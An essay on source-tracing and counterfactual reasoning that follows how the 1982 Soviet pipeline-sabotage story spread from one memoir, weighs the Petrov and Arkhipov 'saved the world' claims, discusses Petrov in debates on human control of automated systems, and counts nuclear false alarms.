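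Rekdal found Hamblin's account vague and undocumented, according to the passages quoted in Tildes' *Academic urban legends about spinach and iron*. He was more persuaded by Mike Sutton, who blamed the inflated nineteenth-century figures on other causes, such as contamination during the analysis or confusion between fresh and dried spinach. People who repeated the decimal-point story thought they were being sceptical, but according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), it has as many errors and unsupported statements as the myth it was meant to correct.

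The real decimal error concerned peas and beans, not spinach. *The wrong old narrative* identifies it in a 1939 article in *Science* and proposes that in the 1970s the researcher Arnold Bender misremembered it, confusing it with the spinach figures.

A writer may cite a good debunking without believing it, or even reading it. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three publications exposing scientific myths. Of these articles, 468 (76%) affirmed the myth and only 40 rejected it.

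### The pipeline story from 2004 to 2026

Safire and the Post both got the story of the explosion from Reed. Safire's column, which appeared in the New York Times on 2 February 2004 and later in the Taipei Times, names Reed's forthcoming book but tells the story as fact. *Reagan Approved Plan to Sabotage Soviets* (Hoffman, 2004) is more careful. As reprinted in The Moscow Times, it attributes the account of the explosion to Reed and uses Weiss's 1996 article only for the wider programme. Hoffman also wrote that nobody had previously disclosed the pipeline sabotage, which should have warned anyone looking for older confirmation.

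A critic of the operation helped spread the story. In The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier*, Matt Bivens, a former editor of the newspaper, called the operation "criminal stupidity" and an act of war. Bivens took his account of the explosion from Reed and Safire, so his acceptance of it adds no evidence that it happened, even though a critic's agreement might seem to carry extra weight.

In *Cold War Software Bugs*, the security expert Schneier (2005) quoted the opening of Hoffman's report, including the explosion, and added that a CIA article from 1996 "also describes this". The article describes the doctored technology but not the explosion. A reader who didn't open it could easily conclude that the CIA had documented the blast eight years before Reed's book.

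Weiner (2007), in *A Brilliant Plan*, an extract from his history of the CIA, *Legacy of Ashes*, went further, stating as fact that the software sent the pressure soaring and that an explosion followed "in the wilds of Siberia". The notes printed with the extract cite Weiss's article and a 2002 interview with Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser. Neither Weiss's article nor the quoted words from Allen mention an explosion, and the notes do not mention Reed. However, Weiner's account matches Reed's on the Canadian company, the stolen software and the months of normal running, so Reed is very likely the source. Allen does support the existence of the broader programme. He said, two years before Reed's book came out, that the Americans fed the Soviets bad computer and oil-drilling technology.

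News of the Stuxnet worm revived the story in 2010. The author of SC Magazine's *From sci-fi to Stuxnet* seems to have plenty of support, but most of it leads back to Reed:

- A list of cyberattacks from the television network SyFy quotes "an air force secretary", who is Reed.
- A passage credited to Wikipedia is the opening of Safire's column, which relied on Reed.
- The CIA article is Weiss's, and the passage quoted from it mentions only "flawed turbines".

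A companion piece, WeLiveSecurity's *From sci-fi to Stuxnet* (2010), points to another retelling on the website Damn Interesting, where its author first found the event described in detail.

The SC Magazine column contains one possible lead. Its author remembered hearing speculation about a gas pipeline while serving in the Navy, apparently before Weiss published in 1996. If that timing is right, the rumour did not come from Reed's book. But the author wrote the memory down only in 2010, after reading the retellings, and named no one who had passed the rumour on. A follow-up interview would be worthwhile, but the memory deserves very little weight until someone does one.

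The story gained a more scholarly source when the National Security Archive posted about it. The post opens by stating as fact that an explosion vaporised a large segment of the pipeline, but near the end the writer admits to relying largely on Reed's recollections. Later retellings mostly left out this admission. Another site, quoted in the comments, treated the blast as something the Archive had brought to light in October 2010. When the Archive later promoted the post again, its introduction mentioned "the subsequent Siberian Pipeline explosion" without qualification.

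Some later accounts doubt the story. In *Cyber Attack* (2014), the political scientist Jon Lindsay was trying to count cyberattacks that had caused physical damage across borders. He knew of Stuxnet and had just read a report of a possible second case, a 2008 attack on an oil pipeline in Turkey. He attributed the 1982 story to Reed and left it out of the count, though including it would have raised the total by half. In *Story of Gus Weiss*, Schneier (2020) was unsure whether there had been an explosion at all, but his 2005 post still carries no correction.

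Headlines are especially likely to leave out doubts about a story. The essay *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982* argues against the story, yet its title attributes the claim to the agency, which had only approved Reed's book for publication. A 2026 article on the website Make Tech Easier calls the event "genuinely unresolved", but its headline states that "the disaster was traced back to a stolen piece of Canadian pipeline software". The news aggregator Fast Feed reproduces that headline in full in *In 1982, a Soviet pipeline suddenly exploded*, but shows an error message in place of the summary, so its readers see the claim without the doubts.

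The sceptical part of the Make Tech Easier article is not reliable either. Its writer cites unnamed former CIA officials and says Pchelintsev remembered only one accident, a small one, although he had described a large fire.

The main retellings fit together as follows:

| Retelling | Source for the explosion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Safire, 2004, in the Taipei Times | Reed's book, before publication | Adds a month, June 1982 |
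| Hoffman, 2004 | Reed's book and an interview with him | Adds "summer of 1982", from the interview |
| Schneier, 2005 | Hoffman | Adds the 1996 CIA article as apparent support |
| Weiner, 2007 | Very probably Reed | Drops Reed's name; adds that Washington steered the Soviets to the Canadian company |
| Damn Interesting, by 2010 | Unclear | Adds that the code posed as an automated system test |
| SC Magazine, 2010 | Reed, through SyFy and Safire | Adds Navy rumours |
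| National Security Archive, 2010 | Reed | Moves the date to around Halloween |
| Fast Feed, 2026 | Make Tech Easier's headline | Drops the doubts; adds that somebody traced the cause |

Some of the new details would require a witness, and nobody has named one. Townhall (2022), for example, describes the "surprise of the pipeline operators" when the control system went wrong, but no operator has ever given an account of the event.

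Other details restate Reed's figure of three kilotons in new terms. Damn Interesting compares the blast to a quarter of the Hiroshima bomb, and the National Security Archive compares it to a seventh of the weapons dropped on Japan. A writer would get these two fractions by dividing three kilotons by different figures for the size of an atomic bomb.

### What a miscount costs

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the explosion happened, then finds ten retellings and gives each a likelihood ratio of 3. If the ten were independent, their combined ratio would be 3^10, or 59,049. The odds would rise to 6,561 to 1, a probability of 99.98%. If all ten copied one source, the combined ratio would still be 3, and the probability would be 25%.

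Good newspapers check what they print, so each retelling should count for a little. Suppose a paper that checks would run the story 90% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false. Publication then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125. Ten such papers, each checking with a different informant, would multiply the odds by about 3.2 and raise the reader's confidence in the story from 25% to about 52%. If all ten checked with Reed instead, the checks after the first would add almost nothing.

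One retelling, the National Security Archive's post, appears in the tree as support for the story but also counts against it, because the post describes the Archive's failed search for official records.

### How to trace a story back

1. Write down the exact claim. "The CIA passed doctored technology to the Soviets" and "doctored software blew up a pipeline" need separate trees, because evidence for the programme is not evidence for the blast.

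2. Open the work that each writer cites and find the sentence that supports the claim. If there isn't one, remove that link. This step removes Weiss's 1996 article from the tree for the explosion.

3. Keep going until the chain reaches someone who claims to know of the event, or a writer who gives no source. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, published in 2025, applies this step to two statistics, one about food and one about water. The water network alone contains 2,926 documents. Its method is to calculate what share of the citation paths end in a document that gives no citation for the claim or does not make the claim at all.

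4. Count the roots, which are the separate sources at the ends of the chains. The pipeline explosion has one known root, Weiss's account as Reed passed it on, plus an unverified Navy rumour. The wider programme has at least two participants on record, Weiss and Allen.

5. Treat an answer from a language model as another copy, because the model learned the story from earlier retellings. If it gives a reference, make sure that the work exists before following it, since language models sometimes invent plausible citations.

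6. List every detail that appears without a source, and see who else uses it. Safire wrote that the pipeline would earn the Soviets $8 billion a year, and the same figure appears in the National Security Archive's post, whose source list names only Weiss and Reed. Either the Archive's writer also used Safire, or both took the number from somewhere else. An odd detail or mistake that two accounts share is often the best sign that they are not independent.

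## Testing whether one person prevented a war: Petrov and Arkhipov

Tracing a story to its first source can establish what somebody did, but not that the act prevented a disaster. Two Soviet officers are famous because of claims that they prevented one, and admirers have called each of them the man who saved the world. Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a missile alarm in 1983, and Vasily Arkhipov, as the story goes, stopped a submarine captain from firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962.

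### Breaking the claim into steps

Such a claim is easier to test once someone has written down the whole route from the event to the disaster:

1. State the change exactly. "If Petrov had acted differently" could mean that he kept quiet, that he confirmed the attack, or that another officer had the shift.
2. List everything that would then have had to happen before the disaster.
3. For each step, look for evidence of what people would have done, such as written procedures, standing orders, or their behaviour in similar situations.
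4. Estimate how likely each step was, assuming that the earlier ones had already happened, and multiply the estimates.
5. Subtract the chance of disaster that remained after what the person really did. The difference is how much the act reduced the danger.

Analysts at RAND use a formal version of this method, the fault tree, to study how a false alarm could lead to nuclear war. A fault tree is a diagram with the disaster at the top and the events that could combine to cause it underneath.

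A long chain of events is less likely than it seems. If a disaster needs five more steps and each has an even chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3%. But that figure assumes the steps are independent, and they often influence one another. A general who sees that two headquarters have accepted an alarm may accept it for that reason alone, just as the newspaper editors printed a story because earlier papers had.

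### The alarm of 26 September 1983

In the popular version, Petrov decided whether a nuclear war would start. Hunt writes in a review of *The Dead Hand* that Petrov had ten minutes to decide whether to launch a counterattack, and that his choice "likely saved tens of millions of lives".

The book under review gives Petrov a smaller part. Its author, David Hoffman, interviewed Petrov and also wrote the Washington Post's report on the pipeline explosion. Chatham House, a British research institute, quotes a passage in which Hoffman says Petrov oversaw the staff who monitored signals from the Soviet early-warning satellites. Petrov could not launch anything. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the General Staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliation.

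Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a military settlement south of Moscow, when the alarm sounded shortly after midnight. The screens showed one American missile, then four more. According to an interview in the Sun Journal, 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked towards his post, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and work. His crew checked the equipment and found no fault. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which only made Petrov more suspicious, and he reported a false alarm. In a newspaper interview with Hoffman, he described 15 seconds of shock and a decision in under five minutes. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) also discusses the incident.

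Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He thought that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He had no confirmation from radar, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had flaws. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and later said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50.

The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight for missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the monitoring satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which were built to detect hot exhaust. The cloud explanation is a guess, but a Soviet commission reportedly reached a similar conclusion, that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

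The evidence for the false alarm is much stronger than the evidence for the pipeline explosion. Yuri Votintsev, a retired colonel general, described the alarm in memoirs published in 1993, and a semi-official Russian history also mentions it, although it gives the month as July. Petrov's log would have been the obvious record from the time, but according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, he didn't keep it during the alarm, and his superiors disciplined him for that.

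Sources disagree on whether the crew could check the warning visually. Chatham House reports that bad weather prevented it, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, writes that the crew checked the satellite picture and saw no missiles. If Podvig is right, Petrov's decision was easier and less of a gamble.

### The people and rules above Petrov

Podvig has made the most detailed case against the claim that Petrov saved the world. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, sets out what had to happen before Soviet missiles could fly:

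1. The satellite control centre sent a warning to the headquarters of the early-warning army.
2. That headquarters forwarded it, with an assessment, to the Air Defence Forces.
3. The Air Defence Forces passed it to the command centre of the General Staff.
4. The duty officer there called the political and military leaders together on a secure line.
5. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it possible.
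6. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear detonations on Soviet soil.
7. The leaders then decided whether to order a launch.

Petrov worked at the first of these steps, but he could not have stopped the alarm from going further. The computer appears to have sent it automatically to the General Staff before Petrov gave his assessment. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone higher up was preparing to treat the alarm as real. Such alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and the people who received them were used to errors. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and the staff at all but one recognised it as a mistake.

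The sixth step matters most. The five reported missiles did not exist, so a policy of waiting for detonations would have prevented a launch even if everyone from Petrov to Andropov had believed the alarm. Ground radars offered another check. They could detect real warheads perhaps 15 minutes before impact, and they would have shown none.

In an October 2022 post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig still gives Petrov a good deal of credit. He sees "absolutely no reason to doubt" Petrov's account and thinks Petrov made the right call under stress. The system's designers were proud that computers made the assessment instead of people, so it took courage to contradict the computers. Podvig also admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack, and that Petrov didn't know either. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have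 saved the world.

Podvig helped Hoffman prepare some of the book's materials and discussed the Petrov episode with him, so he is not a wholly independent check on Hoffman. But they agree about what Petrov did. Podvig's argument is about the levels above Petrov, and for this he draws on other sources, including the work of Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet missile forces.

### Would Moscow have launched on warning?

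Launch on warning is a policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Specialists disagree about whether this was Soviet policy in 1983. If it was, the sixth step does not apply and the alarm was much more dangerous.

Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) traces the policy of absorbing an attack and then retaliating to a dispute among Soviet weapons designers and officials in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A high-level commission considered launch on warning and rejected it. Podvig gives two main reasons. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos, so the Soviet Union could wait and still retaliate. It also had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had very little time to decide. In the early 1980s it began moving towards "launch under attack", which also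 required detonations first but would have missiles leave their silos while the enemy's warheads were still arriving.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied nuclear command systems, held the opposite view. In *Mad Fiction* (2014), he writes that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. He attributes this to fear of decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off from their weapons. A government that expects to lose its ability to give orders has a strong motive to give them early. Blair wrote a book on accidental nuclear war in 1993, but in this review he cites no source for the Soviet policy.

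Other sources agree with Blair. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes the Soviet command system as based on launch on warning until the country broke up. Dvorkin's *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015) lists launch-on-warning strikes among the types of strike that emerged during the Cold War. Part of the disagreement may be about translation, since Podvig uses "launch under attack" for a Russian term that other writers translate as "launch on warning".

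Podvig's view seems to have changed. In 2000 he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous" and said it was unclear what the launch arrangements had been at the time. In *Reducing Accidental Launch Risk* (2006), he treated launch on warning as an option that both superpowers had chosen to keep. By 2025 he considered the danger "somewhat exaggerated", although he still accepted that the Soviet system was technically capable of launching on warning.

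Podvig's present view is better supported. He explains how the procedure worked and why the Soviets designed it that way, while Blair mostly explains why they would have been afraid. The fear of decapitation also fits Podvig's account, because the Soviets responded to it by building backup command posts and a system for sending launch orders after Moscow was destroyed. A government with these backups has less need to fire early. But Podvig relies heavily on interviews and memoirs, and he describes the documentary record of Soviet accidents as virtually nonexistent. Frightened people also might not have followed the written procedure.

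Chatham House stresses that fear, and concludes that the false alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear war. Andropov had started a large intelligence operation in 1981 to look for signs of an American first strike. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before the alarm, and relations were the worst in two decades. Leaders who expected an attack might have believed a report of one. This is a good reason to think Petrov's alarm was more dangerous than the same alarm in a calm year. But it does not explain why leaders who believed the report would have launched, and Chatham House says that Soviet policy was probably to launch under attack.

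When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was asked to press the button during a 1972 exercise, he "trembled" and asked his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise, according to a general whose recollection appears in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). This is weak evidence about how Andropov, the leader in 1983, would have reacted.

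Some invented numbers show how much the chance of war depends on launch policy. Suppose Petrov had wrongly confirmed the attack, and each of the three levels above him had an even chance of accepting his report. If the leaders then had an even chance of launching before any detonation, the chance of war would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6%. If they had only a 1% chance of doing so, it would be about 0.1%. War is unlikely under either assumption, but removing a 6% chance of nuclear war would still be extraordinary.

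People can also repeat the correction without its qualifications. romeosquared.eu (2021) quotes Podvig on Soviet strategy and concludes that Petrov "actually did not save the world", because saving it would have required the Soviets to have a policy of launch on warning. The reasoning is sound, but the piece presents a disputed reading of Soviet policy as settled and adds no evidence beyond Podvig's.

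### The claim that Petrov told no one

In another common version, Petrov kept the alarm to himself. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko says that Petrov wondered whether to inform his superiors and decided not to. Radchenko cites Hoffman's book for this, but Podvig cites the same book and says that Petrov reported his assessment to the higher command centre.

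The mistake is old, and Podvig may have contributed to it. His 2000 article with Forden and Postol says that "Petrov took no action". They probably meant that he didn't confirm the attack, since they also say that the General Staff may have received the warnings automatically and that people there seem to have been calling him. But a hasty reader could easily take the phrase literally. When Peace Magazine reprinted the article in 2001, it kept the phrase and added a note that the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff.

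The error greatly exaggerates Petrov's importance, because his silence alone could have kept the satellite alarm from the leadership only if nobody else knew of it. If the General Staff already had the alarm, he was one of several advisers.

### The submarine B-59

Arkhipov was standing near a man who commanded a nuclear weapon, so fewer steps lay between his decision and an explosion than in Petrov's case. But the evidence for what Arkhipov did is much poorer.

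On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The American navy, which soon blockaded the island, did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October its destroyers cornered one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). According to a Guardian report held by the National Security Archive, sailors on one destroyer packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that they would sink and explode next to the hull. Inside the submarine, the engine compartments reached 65°C and the air was foul.

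American deck logs record the pursuit of B-59, the explosive charges and the time it surfaced, but the only evidence of what its officers said to one another comes from people's recollections.

Retellings centre on a vote. In Arms Control Wonk's version (2010), three officers had promised each other to fire only if all of them agreed. Two voted to fire and Arkhipov voted against. *Vasily Arkhipov*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that most submarines needed two officers to authorise a launch, but B-59 needed three because Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard. In National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouts the best-known line, "We're gonna blast them now! We will die, but we will sink them all".

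### Four accounts from three men

That line comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on B-59. The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi interviewed him for a newspaper article in 1995 and published Orlov's recollections in a book in 2002. In this account, a loud underwater explosion convinced the crew that they were finished, and Savitsky ordered them to get the nuclear torpedo ready. The National Security Archive credits Mozgovoi's book with starting the revelations about the submarines, and a conference in Havana that October made the revelations famous.

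Orlov gave a milder account elsewhere in 2002. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, he still credited Arkhipov with preventing the torpedo's use, but said Savitsky had lost his temper and then calmed down, which is much less serious than deciding to fire.

Arkhipov gave his only known public account at a Moscow conference in 1997, a year before he died. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* describes a different scene, after the submarine had surfaced at night. American aircraft flew over the conning tower, the raised platform from which officers command a surfaced submarine. They switched on searchlights and fired their cannon. Arkhipov says that Savitsky might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it: "That is war." But the light had blinded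 Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders". When he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft were firing to one side.

In his account, Arkhipov mentions no vote, no order to prepare a nuclear torpedo and no intervention of his own. The only thing he describes that might have prevented a disaster is the glare of an American searchlight.

The fourth account is from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya interviewed him in 2012, and the National Security Archive (2022) summarises the interview. Ketov also says the submarine was on the surface. In his version, Savitsky panicked, called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, and tried to go below, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer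 in charge of the torpedo.

| Account | Where the speaker was | Where the crisis happened | Arkhipov's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov, in Mozgovoi's book | Aboard B-59, but not on the conning tower | Under water | Helped to prevent a launch |
| Orlov's milder version, 2002 | The same | Unclear | Helped to prevent a launch |
| Arkhipov, 1997 | On the conning tower with Savitsky | On the surface | None mentioned |
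| Ketov, 2012 | On another submarine | On the surface | Called Savitsky back and calmed him |

The Archive writes that Ketov, Orlov and two other crew members "confirm" that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but also that none of them witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Savitsky was dead by 1997, so Arkhipov was the only eyewitness to that exchange who described it in public. Ketov must have learned about it from someone else. His version is valuable if that person was Savitsky or Arkhipov, but it adds very little if he picked it up from other veterans or from the publicity that followed Mozgovoi's book.

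Arkhipov had reasons to leave things out. He was furious about the 1995 article, which he saw as part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces, and he gave his talk to defend the submarine crews. The Archive reads the talk as implicitly confirming that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo. The talk does support the claim of danger, since Arkhipov describes how a blinded captain might have concluded that he was at war, but it doesn't confirm the order or the refusal, which he never mentions.

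The vote has the weakest support. Savranskaya told the Guardian that two other officers would have had to confirm any order to launch the torpedo, so there may well have been a rule that required three men to agree. But Arkhipov describes no vote, and in Ketov's version there was no time for one, because the order got no further than the stairway. The story that the three men voted and disagreed seems to have grown out of the rule.

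### What the newly released documents can settle

In May 2022 the Russian Defence Ministry declassified more than 30 top-secret documents about the Cuban crisis. Radchenko, who wrote about them with the historian Vladislav Zubok, had hoped to learn more about B-59 from them. He told Meduza in December 2024 that they contained nothing about it, "which in itself doesn't prove anything", and that a report from the submarine might still exist. He called the evidence for the incident "all oral history" and not particularly convincing.

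Radchenko is right not to treat the story's absence from the documents as a refutation. According to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, the documents cover the planning of the deployment to Cuba, the conduct of Soviet troops there and instructions for dealing with foreign vessels. An argument between submarine officers in the Atlantic would probably be missing from such papers whether or not it happened, so its absence is almost no evidence either way.

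In their draft report from December 1962, the commanders complained at length about American harassment but recorded no incident on B-59. The Archive infers that they intended to keep the incident secret. They had a strong motive, since a captain who had nearly started a nuclear war on his own initiative would have ruined himself and probably his superiors. But the report would also have mentioned no incident if none had occurred. The omission slightly favours the sceptics, and the navy's files on the operation are still secret.

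In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an undated essay in Engelsberg Ideas, Radchenko describes the evidence as "contradictory oral history" and quotes an unnamed historian who called the chance of nuclear war resulting from Savitsky's actions "exceedingly small". He suggests that one reason historians dramatise the crisis is that warning people about catastrophe looks responsible.

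Savranskaya's (2005) original research, *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, was more careful than most retellings. She used eyewitness interviews and new Russian publications, and concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders to contemplate using nuclear torpedoes more than once. That could be true even if Arkhipov never argued with anyone.

Some of those who spread the simpler story have corrected it. Nine years after first writing about Arkhipov, the British pacifist paper Peace News told its readers that the story was "a little more complicated than we thought", although it still gives him a key role. The simpler story still appears in headlines. The National Security Archive's list of press coverage includes a Space Daily headline from May 2026 that describes the officer who refused to fire as the reason "most people alive today exist".

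### From one torpedo to a world war

For Arkhipov to have saved the world, four further things would have had to follow from Savitsky's outburst.

First, the crew would have had to obey an order to fire. The captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, but B-59 had not been holed. An exhausted crew might have ignored that condition, but the other officers would at least have had grounds to object.

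The torpedo would then have had to work and reach a target. American ships surrounded the submarine, so this step would have been fairly likely if the first had happened.

Next, the United States would have had to reply with nuclear weapons. According to National Geographic, it would "probably" have used nuclear depth charges. One American record shows the non-nuclear components of such weapons at Guantánamo Bay, but it does not establish that the ships around B-59 had complete weapons ready. President Kennedy was already worried about a clash at sea. In his brother's memoir, as Arkhipov quotes it, he asks whether there is any way to avoid a first exchange with a Russian submarine, "almost anything but that". But once a nuclear weapon had destroyed an American warship, he would have been under enormous pressure to respond.

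Finally, a nuclear exchange at sea would have had to spread to cities. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was horrified when Fidel Castro raised the idea of a nuclear strike on the United States, and he had repeatedly forbidden his commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow. Khrushchev and President Kennedy both wanted a way out of the crisis and were already negotiating. They might still have failed, because neither would have known at first whether firing the torpedo was a captain's mistake or an order from Moscow.

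This last part of the chain is more frightening than anything above Petrov because it starts with thousands of dead sailors instead of a blank radar screen. The evidence supports the claim that there was a real danger of a Soviet submarine using a nuclear weapon that day. It gives moderate support to the claim that Arkhipov helped calm his captain, and very little to the claim that he cast the vote that saved the world.

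### Petrov as an argument for human control of AI

Petrov appears often in arguments for a human in the loop, a requirement that a person approve an automated system's decision before it takes effect. Fujimoto and Benz use him this way, and Chatham House draws the lesson that people must keep oversight of nuclear command as states automate more of it. *The New Fire*, a book on AI by Andrew Imbrie and Ben Buchanan, compares him with the officer in charge of the Dead Hand, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had lost contact. The extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* describes that officer as many ranks below "a senior commander like Petrov", but Petrov was a lieutenant colonel who ran a shift and had no authority to launch.

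These writers are asking what would have happened with no people between the satellites and the missiles. A machine that fired whenever the satellites reported an attack would have fired that night, so the case is strong evidence against building one. Their argument doesn't depend on the claim that made Petrov famous, that war would have followed if he had confirmed the alarm. On Podvig's account, people at several levels stood between the alarm and a launch, and Petrov was only the first of them.

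But a machine that waited for nuclear detonations before firing would not have fired on 26 September 1983, even without a human involved. Podvig considers the policy of not launching on warning to be perhaps the most important protection against false alarms, and either people or computers could follow it. Someone who uses Petrov to argue only for keeping a human in the loop leaves out the safeguard that probably mattered more.

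Petrov's distrust of the system also matters. It had formally entered service only nine months earlier, after rushed development, and many of its satellites had failed. Chatham House reports that he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Podvig writes that operators widely considered the warning systems unreliable and tended to interpret odd signals as malfunctions. A sceptic can therefore reply that the case provides little evidence about people who supervise a system they trust, the situation that worries many writers on AI.

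A calculation shows why trust in the system matters so much. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and that the system always detects a real one. If it also gives a false alarm once in every 100 nights, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the chance of an attack to about 1 in 1,000. The officer should assume a malfunction. If it gives a false alarm only once in a million nights, the ratio is a million, and an attack is about 91% likely after an alarm. An officer who dismissed that alarm because alarms are usually false would be making a serious mistake.

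The reply is strong but does not refute the case. Petrov's best argument was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and it would have counted against an alarm from any system, however reliable. He used knowledge of war and politics that the satellites' software did not. Chatham House points out that programmers could have included the number of missiles, but cannot foresee everything that might matter. Petrov also did not dismiss the alarm as routine. He remembered giving even odds that it was real, while the computer was giving its highest reliability rating.

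Petrov was also an unusual operator. He was an engineer who had helped to debug the system and knew how it failed. Bruce Blair, who had met him, believed that he had not been trained to accept a computer's assessment as final. He was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. Writers who cite him in favour of human oversight are describing an expert's decision, and requiring a person to approve each decision would not guarantee an operator like him.

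The shooting down of the Korean airliner is a grimmer example of the same point. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before the false alarm, Soviet controllers mistook the aircraft for an American reconnaissance plane. The fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights, which should have made someone hesitate. No one on the ground reacted to the report, and the pilot obeyed an order to fire. All 269 people on board died. As in Petrov's case, people were in control throughout, under the same government and in the same tense month, but here they trusted a mistaken identification. Citing Petrov as evidence for human control while leaving out the airliner is selective, because it counts only the case that ended well.

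## Turning false alarms and near misses into rates

Writers often present Petrov's alarm as one of a series. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) recounts the alarm and concludes that a nuclear war "is as likely to start through inadvertence as by design". This claim compares two frequencies, but the article gives neither. The only nuclear attacks so far, in 1945, were deliberate.

The usual argument is that the world has come close to nuclear war many times, so its luck will run out. This may be true, but showing it requires defining what counts as a close call, counting the events that qualify, and estimating the chance that each would have ended in disaster. The conclusion depends heavily on that last estimate. If each of a hundred events had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%, but if each had a 0.01% chance, it would be about 1%.

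A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way, and records can usually settle whether a false alarm happened. A near miss is an event that somebody judges to have come close to disaster, and people disagree about how close is close enough. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 near misses between 1962 and 2002. In 2016 the institute published a list called *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*.

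The 13 cases vary widely. They include a failed coup in Moscow, two crises between India and Pakistan, and a 1973 Israeli meeting at which the defence minister reportedly asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration and the prime minister refused. Only four began with a mistake in a missile-warning system.

### How the Americans counted alarms

The best official count comes from two American senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They explain that officers dealt with a suspicious signal by holding up to three kinds of conference, each more serious than the last:

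1. In a missile display conference, the command posts compared their data.
2. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to help American forces survive an attack.
3. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

From January 1979 to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences, another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

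Even these numbers are open to dispute. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the alarm stayed below that level, so four is probably right. The count also depends on the dates chosen. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978), a note by a White House military aide, records a seven-minute threat assessment conference over a computer mistake in June 1978, just outside the senators' period.

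### Three alarms and what stopped them

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes, although an Air Force history note, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

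Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander wrote in a 1980 letter, which the Archive holds, that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

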